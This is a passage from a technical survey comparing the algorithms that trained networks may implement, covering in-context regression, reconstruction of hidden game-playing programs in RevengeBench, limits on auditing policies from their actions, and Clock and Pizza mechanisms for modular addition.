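On the first row, the gradient step and ridge regression give the same result. The gradient step gives $0.1\sum x_iy_i$ and ridge gives $\sum x_iy_i/(\sum x_i^2+5)$, so they agree whenever the squared inputs add up to 5, whatever the $y$ values are. Changing the $y$ values while keeping the inputs at 1 and 2 therefore can't separate the two methods, but changing the input of 2 to 1 can. With several inputs per example, the methods agree only in directions where the squared inputs add up to 5, so a single prompt with different sums in different directions can separate them.

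In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared a standard 16-layer transformer with all three methods. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples with eight inputs each. They measured the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and each method's, and the distance between the weights those predictions implied. Some prompts had too few examples to determine the coefficients, in which case reasonable methods can give different answers. By both measures, the transformer was closest to least squares.

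A one-layer network was closest to a single gradient step, networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. But gradient descent in the main comparison took only one step or one pass through the examples, so it was a weak baseline for a 16-layer network. Starting from zero, gradient descent converges to the least-squares solution if it takes enough steps, so a close match to least squares doesn't rule out that the network reaches that solution gradually.

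Akyürek and colleagues also decoded the least-squares coefficients from the networks' late layers. This result is consistent with all three methods, because any network that predicts well must contain the coefficients in some form. The decoder was nonlinear, so it may do some of the computation itself, like Mikulik and colleagues' flexible maps.

A network may not use the same method on every prompt. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, trained one transformer on prompts with two noise levels, for which the best ridge penalties differ. It came close to the best predictor for each noise level and did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Networks trained on only one noise level did well on that level and worse on the other. A researcher who fitted a single penalty to the network trained on both would get a value between the two best penalties,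 and the fit would have a persistent error, although the network was doing something close to ridge regression on every prompt.

### Newton's method

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly the prediction improves from layer to layer. They trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on prompts of up to 40 examples, each with 20 inputs. They then froze the model and trained a separate linear readout for each layer to measure how good a prediction could be extracted at that depth.

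Their preferred baseline is the iterative Newton method, which builds up an approximation $M$ to the inverse of $S$:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad \hat w_k=M_k\sum_i y_ix_i.$$

In the first row of the table above, $S$ is 5, so $M$ should approach 0.2. Starting from 0.1, the method gives the following:

| Newton iterations | $M$ | Coefficient | Gradient steps that give the same coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
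| 0 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.500 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 8 |

Each gradient step here halves the remaining error, while each Newton iteration squares the fraction that remains. From this starting point, $k$ Newton iterations always give the same answer as $2^k$ gradient steps. We can therefore distinguish the two methods by how many layers the transformer takes to reach a given prediction, but not from a single layer's prediction alone.

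Fu and colleagues matched each transformer layer with the number of iterations of Newton's method, and of gradient descent, that gave the most similar errors. Between the third and ninth layers, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps, which is strong evidence against plain gradient descent.

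The overall similarity scores are weaker evidence. The transformer's errors had a cosine similarity of 0.991 with those of Newton's method and 0.957 with those of gradient descent. No method can determine 20 coefficients from fewer than 20 examples, so all sensible methods make large and partly shared errors on the first half of every prompt. Even the wrong method should therefore score high. The measure can still detect large differences, since an LSTM trained on the same task was closest to a version of gradient descent that processes one example at a time.

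Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with examples whose variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had when the variance was equal in all directions. The training and test prompts came from the same distribution, so this shows that a transformer can learn to handle uneven data, but not whether the original network could handle it without retraining.

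Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can perform $k$ Newton iterations with $k+8$ layers. With 12 layers, this construction performs only four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network matched. So the network can't be using this construction, and its mechanism remains unknown. BFGS, another method that uses curvature information, also improved at a similar rate to the transformer's layers, and they claim only that the transformer approximates some method of this kind.

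This evidence doesn't rule out GD++ either. Each method's estimate can be written as a combination of powers of $S$ multiplied by $\sum_i y_ix_i$. The highest power is 4 after five plain gradient steps, 63 after five Newton iterations in the form Fu and colleagues use, and 120 after five layers of GD++. GD++ reaches such a high power because each layer replaces every spread with a cubic function of itself. It is thus more like Newton's method than its name suggests, and some of the dispute is about what to call gradient descent. In a footnote, Fu and colleagues cite a later result by Vladymyrov and colleagues, that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method, as support for their own view.

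### Real language models

All these networks were trained only on regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results from such networks are weak evidence about language models, which learn to predict text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product.

One of their objections is that von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs much sparser weights than real models have. In a network the size of LLaMa-7B, an open language model from 2023, over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. However, the layer depends on these two matrices only through their product. Rotating both in the same way fills in many of the zeros without changing what the layer does, so a dense matrix isn't strong evidence against the construction. Their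 objection about the step size is harder to answer, because the construction divides the step size by the number of examples, and it is unclear how a network with fixed weights would do this for prompts of different lengths.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but reordering eight examples changed LLaMa's output probabilities, even more than it changed those of models fine-tuned with methods that depend on order. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, though not an approximate one.

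In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa up to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same examples by gradient descent. The model's most likely next words differed between the two procedures, and they changed less when the prompt was reordered than when prompting was replaced by fine-tuning. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes through a handful of examples, which risks overfitting, so a model that performs a few gradient steps while reading its prompt need not behave like the fine-tuned one. They could not test every part of the model where such steps might take place, and they conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

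In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined a study by Dai and colleagues, which reported that examples in a prompt change a language model's activity much as fine-tuning does. They added a baseline model with random weights, which can't learn from its prompt. Their first measure compares the directions in which prompting and fine-tuning shift the output of the attention layers. Averaged over five datasets, the trained model scored 0.086 and the untrained one 0.088. Training made some difference on a second measure, based on the attention weights, where the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15.

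They also found a flaw in the original form of the first measure, which rescales the activity before comparing the shifts. With this rescaling, two unrelated random shifts can score 0.25, about the same as many of the published similarities.

Another problem is that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on later layers. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction. The average scores rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, but both remain low.

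Deutch and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues' claim differs from von Oswald and colleagues'. In the regression studies, gradient descent adjusts a few coefficients that exist only in the network's activations. Dai and colleagues instead compared in-context learning with gradient descent on the language model's own weights. The evidence from regression therefore doesn't support their claim, and evidence against their claim doesn't weaken von Oswald and colleagues'.

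### The dispute in 2026

Recent work hasn't settled on one algorithm. *Context Collapse* (2026) again derives a form of gradient descent, but only for linear transformers with certain entries of their weight matrices set to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents both ridge regression and gradient descent as possible targets.

Two studies of very small networks favour a direct solution. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) concludes that training mainly teaches a transformer with linear attention the closed-form solution rather than the steps of gradient descent. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), four gradient steps of size 0.5 give about the same error as the trained transformer. Similar errors alone do not show that the network takes four steps,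 and the paper argues that it seems too simple to do so, because a known construction needs a slightly larger network for just two. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a more compact construction might exist.

Gradient descent and the closed-form solution are also hard to tell apart in networks built only from linear attention. The closed-form solution divides by the sum of the squared inputs, but these networks can only add and multiply, so they must approximate the division with a polynomial that works over a limited range of inputs. A fixed number of gradient steps also produces such a polynomial. Testing the network on much larger or smaller inputs would show which polynomial it uses and how far the approximation holds.

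Adversarial attacks can expose such differences by altering the examples in a prompt until the prediction goes badly wrong. If two systems compute the same function, an attack on one should work on the other. According to *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), experiments from 2024 found that attacks on regression transformers transfer poorly, both to classical algorithms and between transformers trained from different random starts. On prompts like these, the networks differ from one another as well as from the textbook methods, so there may be no single algorithm that describes them all.

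## Reconstructing hidden game-playing programs from their play

Nobody knows for certain which algorithm a regression transformer uses, so the comparisons with gradient descent and least squares can't be checked against a known answer. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) set a similar problem where the answer is known. They had the source code of 75 game-playing programs and asked language models to reconstruct each program from its moves.

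### Watching and probing

The hidden programs come from the *CodeClash* tournaments (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), in which eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote and revised programs that competed in six games. Rahmani and colleagues used five of the games. They rated 40 programs per game and hid the 15 strongest, partly to exclude trivial ones such as a poker program that always folds. The hidden programs are 29 to 443 lines long.

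Twelve language models then acted as learners, with five rounds for each hidden program. In every round, the learner received records of the hidden program's games against 20 opponents and a list of the situations where the learner's latest attempt had acted differently. It had 30 steps to study the records and edit its own program.

The learner could also write up to five opponents per round for the hidden program to play, which Rahmani and colleagues call active probing. These opponents might lead the hidden program into a situation the learner wanted to observe, but the learner couldn't set up the situation directly. Certain weak opponents similarly expose differences between optimal strategies in Kuhn poker. In BattleSnake, where each program steers a snake around a grid, GPT-5 wrote an opponent with a fixed order of preferred moves. GPT-5 suspected that the hidden program headed for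 the nearest food, but the program had moved up when this rule suggested moving left. GPT-5 then examined a situation where both moves led closer to food, and concluded that the program broke ties by moving vertically.

### Scoring a reconstruction

The score is the fraction of the initial action distance that the learner closes:

$$\Delta=1-\frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}.$$

$D_0$ is the average distance between the hidden program's actions and those of the starter program that every learner begins with. Rahmani and colleagues call the starter program a random policy in their introduction, but it is a simple working program. $D_{\min}$ is the lowest average distance that the learner's program reaches in any round. A score of 100% means that the reconstruction took the same action as the hidden program in every situation tested.

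Each game has its own distance between two actions, always from 0 to 1:

| Game | Action | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | One of four directions | 0 if the same, 1 if different |
| Halite | A command for each cell the player controls | Share of cells with different commands |
| Poker | Fold, check, call or raise | 1 if only one program folds, otherwise based on the size of the raise |
| RoboCode | A tank's speed, three turning rates and firepower | Average difference, relative to each control's range |
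| RobotRumble | Move or attack in some direction, for each robot | 0.5 for a wrong direction, 1 for a wrong type of action, averaged over robots |

BattleSnake gives no partial credit because a neighbouring direction can be harmless in one position and fatal in another. In poker, a program that raises by 90 chips instead of 100 has probably got the idea right and a constant slightly wrong. The poker distance is the difference between the two programs' values of

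$$c=\frac{\log(1+b)}{\log(1+S)},$$

where $b$ is the size of the raise and $S$ is the player's stack of chips. Checks and calls count as $b=0$.

The following example uses invented numbers and a stack of 1,000 chips.

| Hidden program | Starter program | Distance | Reconstruction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise 100 | Check | 0.67 | Raise 90 | 0.02 |
| Fold | Call | 1 | Fold | 0 |
| Check | Check | 0 | Check | 0 |
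| Raise 100 | Check | 0.67 | Check | 0.67 |
| **Average** | | 0.58 | | 0.17 |

The score is $1-0.17/0.58$, or about 71%. With a yes-or-no distance it would be 33%, because a raise of 90 would then be as wrong as a check. The score also depends on the logarithmic scale, which puts a raise of 100 closer to betting the whole stack (0.33) than to a check (0.67).

The hidden program plays all the test games, and Rahmani and colleagues run the reconstruction on each situation that comes up. Both programs therefore respond to the same situations, and a reconstruction can't raise its score by steering the game towards easy ones. But the test leaves out situations that the reconstruction's own mistakes would lead to, and the LSTMs that copied the exact solution to the trading game did worst in such situations.

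### Results by game and model

Among the twelve models, which all used the same minimal software, GPT-5 had the highest average score, 72%, and GPT-oss-120b the lowest, 34%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 reached 83% with OpenAI's Codex software and a high reasoning setting. Rahmani and colleagues ran only Gemma 4 31B five times on every program. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Game | Best of the twelve models | GPT-5.5 with Codex | Gemma 4 31B, five runs |
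|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 78 | 81 | 66 |
| Halite | 73 | 82 | 63 |
| Poker | 82 | 87 | 69 |
| RoboCode | 73 | 74 | 34 |
| RobotRumble | 72 | 89 | 31 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the best Halite score in the second column, ahead of GPT-5 at 61%, but that ranking may be luck. Their average distances were 0.21 and 0.31, each averaged over 15 programs with one run each. Gemma's distance for the same Halite program varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the GPT models vary as much, the gap of 0.10 is only about 1.3 standard errors. Results for Poker and BattleSnake were much more repeatable.

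A reconstruction can also score above zero while being less like the hidden program than another program from the same pool. As a baseline that involves no learning, Rahmani and colleagues drew five other programs at random from each game's pool and recorded how close the nearest one came to the hidden program. In RoboCode, this distance averaged 0.10. GPT-5's reconstructions were slightly closer, at 0.08, but those of GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B were farther away, at 0.16 to 0.19. The baseline would have scored roughly 65%, compared with Gemma's 34%. Rahmani and colleagues write that all models substantially outperform this baseline, but that isn't true in RoboCode.

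### How much probing added

Rahmani and colleagues ran four of the models with and without probing. The table shows the average distance over all five games, where lower is better.

| Model | Observation only | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and game, probing lowered the distance by 0.013 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.046. The standard error is therefore about 0.01, so the average benefit could be zero. The paper reports an improvement in 16 of the 20 combinations, but its table of rounded distances shows that five got worse.

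Only DeepSeek gained much from probing, and part of its gain may have little to do with information. Its mean distance in poker was 0.12 (standard deviation 0.24) without probing and 0.05 (standard deviation 0.06) with it. A missing or invalid action counts as a distance of 1, so one hidden program on which every attempt crashed, along with 14 other distances near 0.06, would produce the same figures as DeepSeek's results without probing. Probing also gives the learner extra games to study, so a fairer comparison would give the observing learner the same number of extra games against randomly chosen opponents.

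Interventions had helped more in an earlier study by Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* They asked GPT-4o to identify short list-processing programs, rules for generating strings, and equations describing a consumer's preferences. GPT-4o did better when it chose the inputs than when it saw only random examples. Another copy of GPT-4o, given the record of those chosen inputs as plain observations, did worse than the model that had chosen them, so the benefit came partly from the model testing its own guesses. But choosing inputs didn't help GPT-4o work out the winning condition of a board game, where it had to set up a position and propose a move for each query.

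A probe in RevengeBench is even harder to make, because it has to be a working program that produces informative situations in the game. GPT-5 wrote opponents that avoided collisions, so that games would last longer and produce more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

### Typical errors

Many failures were ordinary programming failures. In about 70% of rounds, the models that ran the most commands used up their 30 steps before submitting a program, sometimes because they kept repeating a script with the same bug. In 44% of its runs, Grok-4.1-fast submitted a program that failed during evaluation.

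The final reconstruction was further from the target than an earlier version for 16% to 55% of the hidden programs, depending on the model. The score uses the best round, so it overstates how good the final reconstructions were.

Geng and colleagues describe two reasoning errors, which are proposing a rule more complicated than the data require and overlooking data. In one case, the hidden program returned the third number in a list. GPT-4o proposed that the program sorted the list before returning the third number, but the first example contradicts this. The list was 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 and the output was 5, whereas the third-smallest number is 51.

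### The same actions or the same logic?

Rahmani and colleagues had the source code of both the hidden programs and the reconstructions, but they compared only the programs' actions. GPT-5.5 closed at least 99% of the distance for seven of the 75 programs, but Rahmani and colleagues don't report whether even these reconstructions use the same logic as the hidden programs. They acknowledge that different programs can behave almost identically in a limited number of games, so a reconstruction may be one of many programs that fit those games.

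To test whether the reconstructions were useful, five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the best-reconstructed targets. Their programs won more often when the models had the reconstruction than when they had only the rules of the game, and more often still when they had the real source code. Reconstructions can therefore be useful without being exact, but they don't capture everything useful in the original code. They could be missing a rule that rarely applies, or making small errors in common situations.

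With access to both programs, one could compare their logic directly. If a hidden BattleSnake program calculates the distance to the nearest food, one could look for the same quantity in the reconstruction, change it by the same amount in both, and see whether their moves change in the same way. One could also run both programs on made-up boards that the hidden program would never reach in play.

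Keeping several candidate programs would more accurately represent what the games reveal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) does this by generating many programs and weighting each by how well it explains the observed actions. Rahmani and colleagues adapted this method to generate five candidates from one round of observation, but submitted only the best, which discards the information about the other candidates. Their version, with an average distance of 0.23 for GPT-5, also did worse than repeated editing.

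### A limit on comparing policies from outside

A better learner could avoid many of these errors, but some differences are hard to find for any method that only observes actions. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed. The auditor in the paper can't see a policy's code or weights, but it can choose a state and get the policy's action probabilities there, which is more control than the learners in RevengeBench had.

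The bound uses occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of policies that the auditor might face. The *capacity* of that class is

$$C(\varepsilon)=\log_2 N,$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of balls needed to cover the occupancy measures of all policies in $\mathcal{F}$ whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Each ball has a radius of $1-\gamma$ in total variation, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The capacity is thus roughly the number of bits needed to specify which kind of near-optimal behaviour a policy has. To succeed, the auditor must identify the policy's occupancy measure to within the same radius.

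Suppose that $M$ near-optimal policies in the class are far enough apart to need separate balls. In any one state, all but at most $b$ of them act in the same, ordinary way. If the policy is equally likely to be any of the $M$, then $n$ queries can expose at most $nb$ candidates. The policy is among these with a probability of at most $nb/M$. If it isn't, the auditor has to guess among the remaining candidates, and a lucky guess adds only $1/M$ to the overall chance of success:

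$$P(\text{success})\le\frac{nb+1}{M}.$$

For example, imagine 1,024 corridors, one of which the environment picks at random at the start of each run. Each candidate policy acts unusually in one corridor of its own and normally in all the others. Every action earns the same reward, so all the candidates score the same. The capacity is 10 bits, and $b=1$. A 90% chance of success takes 921 queries. Doubling the number of corridors adds one bit and roughly doubles the queries, so the number of queries grows exponentially with capacity but only linearly with the number of candidates.

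Choosing which states to query doesn't help the auditor much. An observer who watches complete runs needs about 2,350 of them to have a 90% chance of seeing the unusual corridor, only about two and a half times the auditor's number of queries. The search takes much longer if the auditor sees single random actions instead of probabilities. For example, detecting a shift in an action's probability from 50% to 54% among 1,024 candidate states takes on the order of hundreds of thousands of samples.

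The counting argument doesn't depend on the rewards, so it also applies to programs that aren't optimal, like those in RevengeBench, where a learner watched 100 games per hidden program. If a program has a special rule that comes up in one game in a thousand, the chance that it comes up in any of those 100 games is only about 10%. A reconstruction without the rule could still score nearly 100%, and the learner would have little reason to design a probe for it.

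Auditing can be easy even when capacity is high. On an eight by eight grid, there are 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, but an auditor can identify a policy's route in 14 queries by starting at the first corner and asking for the policy's move at each square it reaches. Here each answer rules out many candidates, so $b$ is large. The bound is also weaker if the auditor has good reason to suspect particular states, because the proof treats all candidates as equally likely.

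Another exception arises when a trusted reference policy is itself optimal and training penalises departures from its occupancy measure strongly enough. Every policy that does nearly as well as possible on the penalised objective must then lie close to the reference, so all of these policies fit in one ball and the capacity is zero. An analytic baseline could serve as the reference, but only if it is optimal and the training succeeded. Finally, the bound covers only questions asked from outside, so someone who can read a 443-line program may still find a special rule in the code, however rarely the rule applies in play.

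## Same answers from different internals: modular addition and cloned policies

Reading a program's code can reveal parts of its strategy that can't be seen from its play, but a trained network has only weights to read. Researchers have had some success reading the weights of small transformers that learn *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock face. Modulo 12, for example, 8 + 6 is 2. Even when two of these networks get every sum right, researchers still disagree about whether they use the same method.

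The transformer takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, scores every possible answer $c$, and outputs the one with the highest score. It represents each number by a learned vector called an *embedding*. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which these vectors formed circles. On such a circle, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/n$, $n$ is the modulus and the frequency $k$ is a whole number. With $n=12$ and the lowest frequency, $k=1$, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face.

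### Adding angles or averaging points

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such transformer adds. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza.

The Clock adds the two angles. On the clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, and 2 sits at 60°. The score for answer $c$ is

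$$S_{\text{Clock}}(c)=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

so 2 scores 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87.

The Pizza averages the two points. The average of 8 and 6 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210° and 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling its direction gives 420°, so the answer is again 2. All pairs that add up to 2 have their averages on one line through the centre, and the regions around such lines look like slices of pizza. The score is

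$$S_{\text{Pizza}}(c)=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre, here $\cos 30^\circ\approx0.87$. It depends on how far apart the inputs are:

| Sum | Difference between inputs | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 | Pizza score for 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
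| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is at the centre. The average of 1 and 7, which add up to 8, is also at the centre, so the Pizza can't distinguish the two sums at this frequency.

The Clock algorithm has to multiply to add angles, because $\cos(wa+wb)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$, and an attention layer can do this multiplication. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the network's ReLU units can compute (a ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero). For an average in the direction $t$, the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ doubles the angle. Trained networks use a more complicated combination of the same kind.

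### Several circles at once

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, but some pairs come close, and a network can compensate with circles of other frequencies. The main circles in their Pizza network had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that differ by 26, the extra factor is 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third.

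With only one circle left in the embeddings, this network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero when the inputs differed by particular amounts. With the three main circles, it got 91.4% right. The remaining accuracy came from three companion circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one.

On the clock face, a companion at twice the lowest frequency puts both 10 and 4 at 240°. The network then favours the answer at the opposite angle on the main circle, 60°, which is the correct answer, 2. When the inputs are close together, the companion favours a wrong answer, so it must have less weight than the main circle.

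Adding an ordinary second frequency would not fix the failure on 10 + 4 modulo 12, because every odd frequency gives a factor of zero and every even one gives the correct answer, 2, the same score as 8.

### Telling a Clock from a Pizza

Both kinds of network can answer all 3,481 sums correctly, so their answers agree 100% of the time. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them with two measures. One, *gradient symmetricity*, is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an answer's score with respect to the two input embeddings. A Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect on the score, whereas in a Clock the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

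The second measure, *distance irrelevance*, uses only the scores $L$ that the network gives to correct answers:

$$q=\frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \mathrm{std}(L \text{ when } a-b=d)}{\mathrm{std}(L \text{ over all pairs})}.$$

In a Pizza, the difference between the inputs largely determines the score, so $q$ is low.

| | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
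|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

Constant attention gives both inputs the same fixed weight. A network that uses only the sum of its two vectors has symmetric gradients whatever it does with that sum, so the first network's 99.37% may largely reflect its architecture. The second measure, $q$, is undefined for an exact Clock, which gives every correct answer the same score and so makes $q$ zero divided by zero. The value of 0.85 therefore comes from the network's deviations from an exact Clock.

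Comparing the scores directly with the formulas gives better evidence. For each main circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The Clock formula is wrong for this network but still fits fairly well because it differs from the Pizza formula by only one factor.

Distance irrelevance is a behavioural measure, since it requires only the scores. Two networks can choose the same answers but give different scores, just as two policies can have a high agreement rate but different action probabilities. An observer who sees only the answers would need to intervene, such as by removing circles, to detect the difference. With three circles left, the Clock network still got every sum right.

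Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between constant and ordinary. Pizzas dominated when attention was mostly constant and Clocks when it was mostly ordinary, and in wider networks the switch came closer to ordinary attention. Some networks in between may use both algorithms, on different circles. But only 34% of the one-layer networks with full accuracy met their strict standard for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest had embeddings on lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

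Different random starts alone can also produce different structures. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained a very small constant-attention network with a modulus of 17 from 100 random starts. At one training setting, 18 networks formed circles, as in the Pizza, while 82 formed other arrangements, mostly perfect or imperfect grids. However, the circular networks scored higher on sums held out of training, averaging 60% compared with 47% for the others.

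### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

By the theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, the remainders for those factors determine the answer. Since 12 is 4 times 3, 8 + 6 modulo 12 can be worked out from the remainders for 4 and 3. The sum, 14, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. The answer is therefore 2, the only number in both lists.

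Circles can do the same. The Clock score is 1 for the answers 2, 6 and 10 at frequency 3, and for 2, 5, 8 and 11 at frequency 4. When the two scores are added, only the answer 2 has a total of 2.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, but a circle can still give high scores to a group of answers that are close together on it. McCracken and colleagues call this group an *approximate coset*. Each frequency picks out a different group, and the correct answer is in all of them.

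They proved a bound on how many frequencies this takes. If the $m$ frequencies are random and

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ in the total Clock score. With $n=59$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, five frequencies are enough. Multiplying the modulus by ten raises this only to seven. In their experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks without attention.

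They also found that one cosine in $a$ plus one in $b$ closely fits the input to most first-layer neurons. In many training settings, replacing the neurons with these fits left the accuracy unchanged. With a modulus of 66, all the architectures learned frequencies that divide the modulus more often than other frequencies, as one would expect from the exact theorem.

The approximate coset is a flexible idea, though. A cosine is positive along one continuous stretch of its circle, so any cosine-shaped neuron picks out an approximate coset. Most of the evidence for the shared algorithm is therefore evidence that the neurons are cosine-shaped. The number of frequencies and the preference for divisors are more specific predictions, so they are better support for the shared algorithm.

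### Does the Clock occur at all?

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) go further and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks and one of their Clock networks, and grouped the neurons by frequency. In the groups they plotted for both networks, two directions explained over 99% of the variation. The points formed a filled disc, as averaging predicts, rather than the outline of a circle that a Clock would produce.

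A theorem in the paper explains the disc. If the neurons are sums of two cosines with equal shifts, all their input depends on the sum of the two embeddings. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons keep the two angles separate, and the points form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Neither case allows the Clock, which needs a product. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side did form a torus.

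The group then compared hundreds of networks, some with constant attention and some with ordinary attention, using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance was 0.03 for the positions of the neurons' strongest responses, 0.21 for distance irrelevance, and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. They describe the two kinds of network as very close on every measure, although they label the last difference "very strong" in their table. Neither of the older measures separated every network of one kind from every network of the other.

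They also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention have an extra term that depends on the sum of the angles, as the Clock requires. The dispute may partly concern how much this term matters. McCracken and colleagues' replacement test suggests that networks can often work without it, but that test checked only accuracy. One could repeat it on Zhong and colleagues' Clock network and see whether distance irrelevance stays near 0.85. If it fell to the level of Pizza networks, the extra term would account for the difference in scores, even if no answer changed.

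More recent work has not settled the matter. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (a different Nguyen from the one in the genetic-algorithm studies), cites the unifying account but says that different architectures can yield different solutions. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised networks, built from different combinations of cosine and square waves, approach perfect accuracy as they get wider. Several different constructions are therefore compatible with perfect accuracy, regardless of which ones training tends to produce.

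### Levels of description

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm with breadth-first search, which visits a starting point's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Two programs can both do this while storing the list of places to visit in different ways. Whether a Clock and a Pizza have the same mechanism similarly depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Level | What the description covers | Do a Clock and a Pizza match? |
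|---|---|---|
| Answers | The chosen $c$ for each pair | Yes |
| Abstract algorithm | Several frequencies that together single out the answer | Yes |
| Steps at one frequency | Adding angles or averaging points | No |
| Weights | Which frequencies, and which neurons carry them | No, and two Pizzas needn't match either |

The level of detail needed to describe a network's strategy depends on what one wants to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a network needs for a larger modulus. Predicting which sums go wrong when someone removes a circle requires knowing whether the network averages points or adds angles.

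Listing things in an unhelpful order can also hide structure. Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found no small set of important frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. But replacing each number with its logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, and looking up $3^5$, which is 5.

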